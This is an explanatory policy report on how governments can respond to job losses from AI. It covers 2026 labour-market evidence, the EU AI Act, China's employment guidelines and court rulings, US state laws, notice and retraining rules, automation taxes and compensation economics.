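# How governments can respond to job loss from AI: regulating the technology and protecting people's wellbeing directly

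## AI, job loss and the help that already exists

AI can do a growing share of paid work, and governments can respond to the job losses that may follow in two broad ways. They can use rules, limits or taxes to shape how firms automate, or they can help the people who lose out through insurance, retraining, cash, public jobs, services or a stake in the profits. Most rich countries already do some of both. How much more they need to do, and of which kind, depends partly on how AI is affecting employment, how losing a job affects people, and how far existing programmes reach.

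### From automated tasks to lost jobs

Economists who study AI usually break a job down into tasks. Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI’s impact on work*, gives the example of a receptionist who greets visitors, transcribes and proofreads. Grammar software can do all of the proofreading and voice-to-text software can speed up the transcription, but neither greets visitors. Automating tasks in this way does not by itself put anyone out of work.

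The effect on jobs depends on how the employer responds. Suppose a medical practice with four receptionists needs only three with AI. If it dismisses the fourth, she is displaced, meaning she loses her job because the practice no longer needs the work, regardless of her conduct. If it waits for someone to retire and leaves the post empty, nobody is displaced, but hiring falls and school-leavers have one fewer opening. If many practices do the same, more applicants compete for the remaining jobs and employers can hold down pay. The practice could also keep all four receptionists if cheaper administration lets it see more patients.

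These differences matter for policy because most support responds to an event, such as a dismissal, which can trigger an unemployment benefit. When a vacancy never appears, there is no event to trigger support.

### What the data of 2026 show

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the United States, where the labour market was weak but not in crisis at the end of 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, while prices rose 3.7%. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that job growth averaged 71,000 a month in 2026. It also quotes the economist Dean Baker,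 who was not alarmed because, with net immigration near zero, even the autumn's pace of 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. AI is adding jobs as well as removing them, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

National totals can hide differences between groups of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at client firms of the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could take over or speed up. They found no economy-wide displacement up to June 2026. Employment in the sample had grown about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

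Since November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which extends the study month by month, shows the same pattern within single occupations. The numbers of customer service representatives and software developers have fallen among the youngest workers and grown among older ones.

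Nearly all of this comes from lower hiring. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and job exits fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If AI were displacing workers from existing jobs, exits would have fallen less in the most exposed occupations. Little of the adjustment has come through base pay.

The study's own checks leave it uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Without any controls, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how many graduates each occupation employs, the difference halved to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduate hiring may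 have slumped for reasons unrelated to AI. But controlling for education could equally remove part of AI's own effect, since language models are strongest at the written, standardised knowledge that degrees teach. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to modelling choices.

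However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. An explanation based on interest rates or remote work would not predict this difference. AI is probably responsible for some of the shortfall, but nobody yet knows whether its share is a tenth or most of it.

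Employers' own statements do not settle the question. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts US companies announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the total at 75,321 for November 2026, up 71% on October, and at 692,510 for the year to date, down 41% on 2025. Companies blamed AI for 28% of the November cuts and market and economic conditions for a third, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, according to figures relayed by CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Those AI-attributed cuts amount to about one job per thousand US workers.

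The November count of AI cuts was also more than sixteen times October's, a jump too large to be explained by one month's change in the technology. Companies announce cuts at irregular intervals, and some announcements describe plans years ahead. Procter & Gamble, one of November's announcers, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A company may also prefer to tell investors about automation than about weak sales, because it looks better. The count can also miss job losses caused by AI. A firm that loses customers to a rival with better AI will lay people off and cite poor demand, and a firm that stops recruiting announces nothing. Any benefit reserved for people "displaced by AI" would need a test of whether AI caused their job loss, and researchers with millions of payroll records have not managed to build one.

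### Who could adapt, and what a lost job costs

Exposure measures where AI might change work, and a worker in an exposed job may gain from the change. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure with a measure of adaptive capacity to identify who would struggle if exposure led to job loss. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the paper in January, and it draws on research at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The index of adaptive capacity has four components for each occupation: the savings workers can readily draw on, how well their skills carry over to growing occupations, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and how many of them are 55 or older.

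The resulting numbers are easy to misquote, so the cut-offs matter:

| Group | US workers | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed | 37.1 million | Occupation in the top quarter for AI exposure |
| Highly exposed, better placed to adapt | 26.5 million | Also above the median for adaptive capacity |
| Highly exposed, poorly placed to adapt | 6.1 million | Also in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity |

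The remaining 4.5 million fall between the median and the bottom quarter. The 6.1 million are 4.2% of the workforce that Manning and colleagues studied, and about 86% of them are women. Most do clerical and administrative work, including 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and 965,000 receptionists. These workers make up an unusually large share of employment in college towns and small state capitals. None of these figures is a forecast of layoffs.

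The scores are also averages across whole occupations, so they don't show differences between workers in the same occupation. Software developers rank among the well-placed, with good pay, savings and varied skills, but young developers are one of the groups whose employment has fallen most since 2022. A 23-year-old who cannot get a first job has neither the savings nor the professional network that raise the occupation's score, and the index does not count her because it covers only people already in work.

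*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, is the classic estimate of how much people's earnings fall when they lose an established job. Through the early 1980s, it followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years at the same firm, and compared those who left during a mass layoff with similar workers who stayed. A simple before-and-after comparison would have understated the loss, because the displaced workers' pay would otherwise have kept rising. Their earnings began to slip before they left, dropped sharply when they did, and then only partly recovered. Six years later they still earned about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Losses were substantial even for those who found work at similar firms.

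Pennsylvania's steel and manufacturing towns were in deep trouble at the time, so the figure may be high. When Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek repeated the analysis in Connecticut, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* (2010), they found an initial drop of more than 30% and a loss of up to 15% after six years. Someone who would have earned $40,000 a year would lose up to $6,000 a year at the Connecticut rate, compared with $10,000 at the Pennsylvania rate. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (2023), Antoine Bertheau and colleagues applied one method to seven European countries. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times those in Denmark and Sweden, largely because displaced workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one policy, but it shows that losses as large as Pennsylvania's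 are not inevitable.

Workers also lose more when they are laid off at a time of high unemployment. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that American men who lose their jobs in a mass layoff lose the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the next two decades if national unemployment is below 6% when they are laid off, and 2.8 years if it is above 8%. All these studies cover workers with some years in the job, who have more to lose than recent recruits, and they measure only financial losses, not the damage that job loss does to health and life satisfaction.

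### Three scenarios

Past layoffs are a guide to AI's effects only to the extent that AI resembles past causes of layoffs. Manning and colleagues say their index, which relies mostly on evidence from local job losses, is most informative when one worker loses a job and related occupations stay healthy. They say it is less informative when AI hits a cluster of related occupations, or the whole economy, at once. Most discussion of job loss from AI refers to one of three scenarios.

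In a **short rise in unemployment**, some firms shed workers faster than others hire them, perhaps for a year or two, and then hiring recovers. Most people's skills keep their value, but they need enough income to live on until they find work. The sign of this is an unemployment rate that rises across many occupations and then falls.

**Lasting decline in some occupations.** Total employment holds up, but some occupations, such as clerical work, shrink permanently. A displaced receptionist can find another job, though probably in a different occupation and at lower pay. The national unemployment rate may barely change, so employment and hiring by occupation are better warning signs. The losses that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan measured are mainly of this kind.

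In **a general shortage of paid work**, AI and robots do most tasks more cheaply than people, including the new tasks that growth creates, and far more people want work than can find it at a wage they can live on. Retraining doesn't solve this because there are too few jobs to retrain for. Output could still be high and rising, so the problem is how to distribute the income that people used to earn from work.

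The evidence up to late 2026 fits an early, mild form of lasting decline, confined to entry-level hiring, if AI is the cause. Unemployment of 4.0% is hard to reconcile with either of the other scenarios. Low immigration and an ageing population explain much of the fall in the US labour force, so it is weak evidence of a general shortage. But payroll data reflect the systems that firms had adopted by the summer, and those systems are improving quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to predict whether the gap will widen or close. One scenario can also follow another, and in the first months a government might be unable to tell which one it is in.

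### The help that already exists

Rich countries already run three kinds of programme for people without work. Unemployment insurance pays part of a worker's former earnings for a limited time, usually months, to people who have a sufficient work record, lost their job through no fault of their own and are looking for another. Contributions from employers, and in many countries from workers too, usually finance it. Active labour market policy aims to help people find work sooner or find better jobs, through job-search support, retraining and subsidies to employers who hire. Social assistance is the last resort, and provides cash or help in kind only to households whose income, and often savings, fall below a set level. It is funded from general taxation and requires no work record.

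These programmes work best when unemployment rises briefly. A displaced receptionist can claim benefits, get help with applications and find another job before the payments stop. If her occupation is in lasting decline, her income may stay lower for years, but the payments last only months and end once she takes another job, even a worse-paid one. The programmes do little for graduates who have never been hired, although this kind of loss shows up most clearly in the 2026 data. In the US, a graduate with no earnings record can't claim unemployment insurance, and she will get little social assistance if her parents support her.

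## Regulating technology, slowing automation and protecting people

A government can close gaps in its benefits to help people such as a graduate with no job offer or a receptionist whose pay has fallen permanently. It can also try to preserve jobs by making workers harder or more expensive to replace. And it can regulate AI itself, as many governments already do for reasons that have little to do with employment. Politicians often discuss all three as "regulating AI", although a country can do a lot of one and none of another.

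### What each response acts on

Technology regulation sets rules for how companies build, sell or use AI. These rules can require companies to test systems for safety or tell callers that they are talking to a machine, and can ban hiring software that discriminates. They succeed if the system works safely and fairly, whether or not it replaces workers.

A brake on automation is a rule or tax meant to slow the replacement of workers, whether or not the AI replacing them is safe. A law requiring a human driver in every lorry would be a brake on automation if it stayed in force after driverless lorries became safer than those with drivers. A brake succeeds only if firms replace fewer workers or replace them later.

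Direct protection is public action that supports people's income, work, health or security without changing the technology. Unemployment insurance, for example, pays a medical receptionist the same amount whether she lost her job to software, a merger or a drop in patients.

Policies that slow automation are meant to keep employers from replacing workers, so they have failed if an employer replaces a worker anyway. Policies that protect people start to help at that point.

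Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), published in June, sorts the same policies into four groups according to their purpose. They match the three responses only in part:

| Brookings group | Purpose | Examples | What the policy acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Buy time by slowing automation | Laws requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions; bans on AI in place of teachers | The use of the technology |
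| Steers | Push employers towards AI that supports workers, and workers towards safer occupations | Taxes on firms that replace staff; recruiting more nurses | Technology for employers, people for workers |
| Buffers | Reduce the harm of disruption | Unemployment insurance; a right to retraining | People |
| Shifts | Change the role of paid work and the ownership of wealth | A shorter working week; public wealth funds | People |

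The framework has no separate group for ordinary safety regulation, which counts as a brake only when it happens to keep a person in the job. The steers include some policies that act on people and others that act on technology. Training a school-leaver as a nurse affects her prospects, while withdrawing a subsidy from a firm that automates affects the firm's choice of technology. This matters little for the framework's argument that governments should use all four groups together instead of looking for a single fix. But it makes the framework poorly suited to judging whether a government that has regulated AI has thereby protected anyone's livelihood.

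### What the EU's AI Act leaves alone

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is a good test of that because it is one of the most comprehensive AI laws and deals with employment explicitly. The Act's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists the areas in which a system counts as high-risk, and point 4 is employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Point 4(b) covers software that managers use to decide on existing staff's terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor performance.

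The European Commission's help desk for the Act says that 4(a) covers, for example, a system that evaluates jobseekers and recommends which of them to refer to employers. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers who use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must tell workers beforehand that they will be subject to it.

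The EU AI Act's *Recital 57* (2024), part of the explanatory preamble, gives the reasons for these duties. Hiring and promotion systems may perpetuate discrimination against women, some age groups, disabled people or people of certain origins, and monitoring may undermine privacy. The recital mentions livelihoods, but the danger it describes is an unfair decision about a person, not a fair decision that the firm no longer needs anyone.

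Point 4 covers software used to choose which workers to dismiss, but not software that replaces them. If the medical practice with four receptionists buys a system that answers routine calls and books appointments, and dismisses all four because the system works well, point 4 does not apply. The supplier has to make sure that callers know they are talking to a machine, and the Act requires little else. If the practice instead keeps two receptionists and uses software to decide which two, that software is high-risk.

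Safety rules can slow automation as a side effect, since compliance costs money and human oversight requires humans, though one person can oversee a system that does the work of dozens. They can also speed it up. Brookings points out that catching AI's mistakes is, for now, a vital role for human workers. If regulation makes systems more reliable, employers have less reason to pay people to check them, and a safer AI receptionist, for example, becomes a better substitute for a human one.

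Some legal scholars think the EU AI Act does too little even for the workers it covers. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that a framework built around product safety cannot deal with the unequal power between employers and employees, and calls for separate rules for particular sectors. The Act leaves room for such rules, because Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or pass laws more favourable to workers. According to *Recital 92*, employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers also still apply to decisions about using AI. European rules on job loss are therefore found mostly in employment law. Under the EU's collective redundancies directive, for example, an employer planning large layoffs must consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities, whatever the reason.

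Employers do not yet have to follow the high-risk rules. The duties for employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also late. The Commission published drafts for consultation only on 19 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

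### China puts all three into one document

China's central government has tried to combine the three responses. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, released guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises them as 18 tasks in six areas. Many of the tasks promote AI through start-ups, new occupations and training courses. The parts about displacement are short and easiest to judge from the full text on the government's website, 中国政府网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026).

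Item 6 tells officials to favour AI where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous, and to be careful about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. It also encourages firms to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. Under item 7, when officials review an AI project that could cause a large employment shock in a field with controlled market access, they must assess the risk to jobs at the same time. In other fields, they should assess this risk as circumstances allow.

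Item 12 protects people directly. It provides career guidance, training, job referrals and help with starting a business to eligible workers displaced by AI, and requires officials to pay unemployment insurance on time and in full. Item 13 regulates the technology, much as the EU does, by targeting discriminatory or invasive algorithms in personnel management.

Very little of this is binding, according to 虎嗅网's *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026), a legal analysis by Zhang Ying on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The guidelines encourage and guide companies but create no new legal duties for them. The State Council did not define a "large" employment shock, prescribe a method of assessment or set penalties. Zhang still expects the job-risk assessment to matter most, because it is part of an existing review and later rules could turn it into a real checkpoint. 新京报's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), a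 report by the Beijing News, adds that the buffer period has no set length or rate of pay. The guidelines also announce no new budget, and existing rules already provide the benefits in item 12.

Reviews in Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, give some idea of what an assessment might do. The county had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects by the end of November 2025, according to 新京报. Developers submit a self-assessment, and the local labour department reviews it, sometimes with outside experts. In one case, officials found that a project would need AI specialists the county did not have, and began planning training. In another, they put a virtual power plant platform on hold, partly because it would support too few jobs. These were general reviews of investment projects and predate the October guidelines. They do not show whether the county would stop a project because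 it would eliminate existing jobs.

The most direct idea for slowing automation comes from the Chinese province of Jiangsu, which said in September that it would explore a minimum share of human work in labour-intensive industries. It has not set a number. Such a rule would keep people doing work that machines could do just as well, and firms, their customers or both would bear the cost.

Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, write that the guidelines aim to move policy from reacting to layoffs towards limiting displacement beforehand. That aim competes with the guidelines' call for faster AI adoption. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had already adopted AI by the end of 2025. Pak (2026), in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, reports that workers are vulnerable because the country's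 top leaders are pushing AI while the economy is sluggish. Officials whose superiors want both faster adoption and less displacement will probably use the discretion in item 6 sparingly.

### American states legislate and Congress proposes

In the United States, the binding limits on automation are state laws, and they cover few workers. Brookings reports that Illinois passed laws in 2025 that prohibit using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California has defined community college faculty as human beings. In 2024 it also passed a "human-in-the-loop" law, which requires human judgment in certain decisions made with the help of algorithms, such as whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. A politically mixed group of states has since enacted versions of that law.

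These laws show that one rule can both regulate safety and slow automation. Illinois legislators could defend the therapy law solely as a protection for patients, who might be harmed if a chatbot mishandled a crisis. As a side effect, the law partly protects therapists' jobs. The protection is only partial because therapists can still use AI for administrative work, which may let them see more clients, and a clinic may then need fewer therapists. If chatbots became demonstrably better than people at therapy, the safety argument would disappear and lawmakers would have to decide whether to keep the rule to protect jobs.

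Most professions that have won such laws are licensed and directly responsible for patients, students or people's legal rights. Legislators in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and elsewhere have proposed going further by stopping AI from replacing media workers, schoolteachers or commercial truck drivers, but Brookings still listed these bills as pending in June 2026. Office clerks, secretaries and receptionists make up most of the highly exposed workers with little capacity to adapt. Their jobs require no licence and carry no such responsibility, and a legislator would find it hard to argue that automating tasks like filing invoices endangers the public.

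Other bills would only collect information. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would make large employers report to the Department of Labor every quarter on AI-related layoffs, hiring and retraining, and on posts left unfilled because of AI. The last item is the most useful, since layoff counts miss it. But employers would decide for themselves which changes were due to AI, and a firm worried about its reputation could blame the economy instead. The bill would not slow automation or pay anyone, but it would help governments learn sooner which of the three scenarios they are in.

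Other state bills target employers' choices or workers' skills. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or denying those companies subsidies. Several New Jersey bills would create a right to retraining. In Congress, many recent bills would set up training programmes, CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported in October. That month, Senator Ron Wyden also proposed longer unemployment benefits when joblessness jumps.

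The Trump administration has concentrated on training too. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to use existing funds for rapid retraining of workers displaced by AI, and to study AI's effects on the labour market. The administration has also opposed state AI rules, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state law that slows automation by restricting AI is more exposed to such a challenge than a state benefit would be.

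### Britain, the EU and Singapore

Powell and Jung (2026) argue in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a progressive British think tank, that European governments have put more effort into growing their AI industries than into restraining the technology or creating new protections for people. They describe policymakers in the UK and the EU as stuck between promoting AI and guarding against clearly defined risks, and find efforts to share the gains "lacking entirely". The British government dropped a planned AI bill from the parliamentary session in June 2025. In January 2026 it set up a unit on AI and the future of work, and expanded a programme that aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030.

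Powell and Jung's criticism is fair if it refers to new measures that give the public a stake in AI's profits. It would be unfair to European social policy as a whole, since European welfare states redistribute a great deal of income whatever its source. The EU also has a fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helps member states pay for training and job-search support after a large restructuring. It usually requires at least 200 lost jobs, and it covers those lost to automation. If a hundred medical practices each cut two receptionists, the total would reach that threshold, but such funds easily miss cases like this because no single employer has restructured.

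Singapore relies mainly on voluntary frameworks for AI governance and has used its new funding to support people directly. Since April 2025 it has paid lower- and middle-income residents who lose a job involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months if they take part in job-search activities. The country had long avoided unemployment benefits of any kind. It introduced the payments without restricting automation, and recipients do not have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

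None of these British, European or Singaporean measures limits how many workers a firm may replace or directs firms to slow automation. China's guidelines do direct firms to slow down, but only in some industries and without penalties. The governments differ most in how far existing employment law restricts dismissal, particularly in how much notice and retraining it requires.

### Notice before layoffs

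A compulsory notice period can be seen as a way to slow automation, because it delays dismissals, or as a way to protect workers, because it gives them time and pay. Which description fits better depends on how long the notice period is.

Under the US WARN Act, employers with at least 100 employees generally have to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. A rule like this hardly affects the decision to automate. If a firm replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 a year with software that costs $10,000 a year, it saves $30,000 a year. Sixty days of her wages come to about $6,600, which the firm recovers in 80 days. If it gives notice before the software is ready, it may lose nothing. The rule protects the clerk directly, even though her employer pays for it, because she has two months to look for work while she still has a salary. It applies whatever the reason for the layoff.

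With two years' notice, the firm would owe her $80,000 and would need almost three years to earn it back. Many firms would then put off automating or avoid hiring clerks. The longer notice period alone would have turned the rule into a brake. China's buffer period could therefore be either, since the State Council left its length open.

Chinese law already sets a short notice period. An employer with a legal ground, such as a major change in circumstances, can end a contract by giving 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay instead, according to The Beijing News (新京报). The rule does little to slow employers down, because a firm that pays can dismiss the worker the same day. The newspaper also describes a subtitle translator, Ms Guo, whose company gave her work to AI. She negotiated a month to look for another job while still employed. Afterwards she still had no job to go to, and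 a later leaving date would not have created one.

### A duty to retrain

Chinese judges have gone further than the guidelines. A Hangzhou court ordered a company to pay 260,000 yuan, about $39,000, to an employee it dismissed after AI took over his work, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*. Courts in Beijing and Guangzhou have ruled similarly. The courts reasoned that adopting AI is a business decision, so it isn't an outside change in circumstances that would justify ending a contract. According to 虎嗅网, to justify a dismissal an employer must prove that it exhausted retraining and reassignment, that it negotiated reasonably, and that the position is permanently gone.

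If the firm has other work to offer, this duty protects the worker and allows the automation to go ahead. The Beijing News gives the example of Yuchen, a customer service agent at the online retailer JD.com with almost ten years' experience, who became an AI trainer and now corrects the company's chatbot. JD.com says it has moved several thousand customer service staff into upgraded roles. But if the firm has no other work, it must either keep an employee it does not need or pay to dismiss her, so the duty slows automation. JD.com, which is much richer than most companies, plans to retrain 700,000 manual workers for new roles but expects robot maintenance to employ only about 10,000 of them, or 1.4%.

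The effect of a right to retraining also depends on who pays for it. A publicly funded right protects workers directly but doesn't slow automation, because it leaves the employer's costs unchanged. When the employer has to pay, automating costs more for each worker replaced.

The rulings are easier to get round than they sound. Employers can cite poor performance or a reorganisation, and the court will then look mainly at whether they followed the correct procedure. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the position still exists, and 虎嗅网 doubts that a court would find it unlawful to dismiss the other seven. The duty covers only people who already have a contract, so it does nothing for young applicants whom firms no longer hire, and it may even make firms more reluctant to hire them.

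French employers may cite technological change as an economic ground for dismissal, whereas the Chinese rulings do not accept AI as a reason to begin a dismissal. Le Recul presents the two positions as exact opposites, but this overstates the difference, because both countries require the firm to look for another role for the worker. In France, the employer must try training, adaptation and redeployment before an economic dismissal.

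### An automation tax that pays for benefits

Almost a decade ago, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the best-known proposal of this kind, a "robot tax" that would slow automation and, as Brookings recounts, raise money for retraining and other help. These two aims conflict, because the more the tax slows automation, the less money it raises.

An invented example makes the conflict visible. Firms plan to automate 100 jobs and must pay a tax on each one, and every $1,000 of tax persuades them to keep four of the jobs:

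| Tax per job | Jobs automated | Jobs kept | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 80 | 20 | $400,000 |
| $12,500 | 50 | 50 | $625,000 |
| $20,000 | 20 | 80 | $400,000 |
| $25,000 | 0 | 100 | $0 |

A tax of $5,000 per displaced worker and a tax of $20,000 both raise $400,000. The lower tax leaves 80 displaced workers to share the money, or $5,000 each, and the higher one leaves 20, with $20,000 each. At $25,000, nobody loses a job to automation and the fund is empty. That is a problem only if other people need help too, and in practice the fund would probably also have to support workers whose employers lost business to automated rivals abroad, and graduates who couldn't find a job. They would need the money when the tax was preventing the most automation and therefore raising nothing.

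A government can slow automation and protect people through separate policies. It could tax automation and use the revenue to cut other taxes, which would slow automation without giving people any new protection. It could also pay for retraining out of income tax or VAT, without changing the price of automating.

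## The argument for protecting people directly

A government that can slow automation and protect people through separate policies still has to decide how much of each to do. Ayres, Edlin and Shiller (2023) argued for both in *The AI Age Requires Inequality Insurance*, a newspaper column published in December 2023, just after negotiators in Brussels reached a provisional deal on the AI Act. The three American scholars of law and economics compared AI to a flood, with regulation as the sea wall and compensation as the flood insurance, and pointed out that people who live by the sea use both. They did not object to the AI Act, but it did not deal with mass unemployment or a sharp rise in inequality. They thought no regulation could rule those out without also giving up the wealth that AI promises.

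Their insurance is a tax rule that automatically raises income tax rates on high earners if inequality passes a set limit. In one version, the government resets the tax on the top 1% every year so that their share of after-tax income never exceeds today's. Ayres and colleagues illustrate the rule's limits with an extreme case. Suppose the top 1% now receive 20% of all income before tax, roughly the world average, and AI eventually brings them all of it. The government would have to take 80% of their income and give it to everyone else just to restore today's pre-tax distribution, and it would need more to pay for its own work. Rates that high could discourage people from working, so the three would settle for partial cover, like a policy with a deductible.

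The comparison with flood insurance is loose, because flood insurance pays the owner of the flooded house, while this tax rule responds to a national statistic. If 100,000 receptionists lost their jobs but the top 1% took no larger share of income, the rule would do nothing. Even if it raised money, someone would have to decide how to get it to individual receptionists. Ayres and colleagues mention a basic income and wage subsidies but do not choose between them.

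### Alongside regulation, or instead of it

Governments would still need safety rules for AI even if they protected people's incomes well. Unemployment benefit does nothing for a patient harmed by a chatbot or a job applicant screened out by biased software. In *AI could destroy the labor market*, Bruenig (2026) separates AI's direct effects, such as cheating in schools or chatbots that displace friendships, from its effects on how income is distributed. The direct effects are hard to predict, and each will probably need its own remedy. Unequal incomes are an old problem, and he thinks ordinary welfare policy can handle them.

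The claim is more plausible when it concerns brakes on automation. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, come close to making it, since they treat the policy problem as one of redistributing income among workers without limiting the technology. To drop the brakes and rely on protection, a government would need four premises to hold:

1. Much of the job loss comes from AI that works as intended.
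2. Blocking that AI gives up output that could have compensated the people who lose.
3. Compensation can make good what they lose.
4. The state will actually compensate them.

The case for having both policies can survive if some of these are only partly true. The case for relying on protection alone can't.

### Harm from AI that works

When software takes over a receptionist's calls, she loses her job because the software works, and its makers often intend that result. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, writes in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) that AI companies sell their products by promising lower labour costs, and that customers justify buying them on the same grounds. Casar is campaigning for a tax on AI, but Anthropic, which sells AI, partly agrees with him. The company's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) concedes that some displacement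 may be intrinsic to the technology, though Anthropic cannot say how much.

Jackson and Kanik use a mathematical model to show why better AI can make some workers worse off. They divide workers into those whom AI can replace, such as customer service staff, those who build AI, and those who do neither, such as doctors and teachers. Employers will not pay replaceable workers more than it costs to have AI do the same work. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and these workers' wages fall with it, even though national output is growing. Doctors' and teachers' pay rises in line with output, and the pay of people who build AI rises faster. Nobody in the model becomes unemployed. Replaceable workers move to lower-paid tasks that AI does not do, so a benefit only for the unemployed would not help them.

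Some layoffs that employers blame on AI don't fit this description. A firm may replace its staff with a system that then fails its customers. Regulation that requires better testing or more honest marketing could prevent those layoffs, at least until the systems improve.

### Can the winners afford to pay?

Blocking automation is wasteful only if the winners would have gained more than the losers lost. Economists usually check this with the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that a change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether the landowners should be compensated was a political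 question, on which economists had no special authority.

Suppose automation gains the winners 100 and costs the losers 60. If moving money were free, the winners could hand over 60 and keep 40. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and benefits cost money to run, so part of what the winners give up never arrives:

| Share lost on the way | What the winners must give up to deliver 60 | What they have left of their 100 |
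|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 75 | 25 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 120 | Not affordable |

In general, if a share *s* is lost in the transfer, the winners must pay L/(1 − *s*) to deliver L. They can afford full compensation as long as *s* is no more than 1 − L/G, where G is their gain. Here that limit is 40%.

Real tax systems may be close to it. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2014) uses US income tax returns from 2012 to estimate what it costs to move money between rich and poor. A tax rise that leaves a high earner a dollar worse off raises only about 65 cents, because she earns less and so pays less tax. Giving low earners a dollar through a tax credit for workers costs the government about $1.15, because some recipients adjust their earnings to get a bigger credit. The rich therefore give up about $1.77 for each dollar that benefits the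 poor (1.15/0.65). At that rate, compensating the losers in the example for their loss of 60 would cost the winners 106, slightly more than they gained.

That estimate is for small transfers from the top of the income distribution to the bottom through the existing income tax. Other taxes could waste less. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that the long-run gains from machines that replace labour may go to the owners of resources in fixed supply. A government could tax those owners heavily without reducing the supply.

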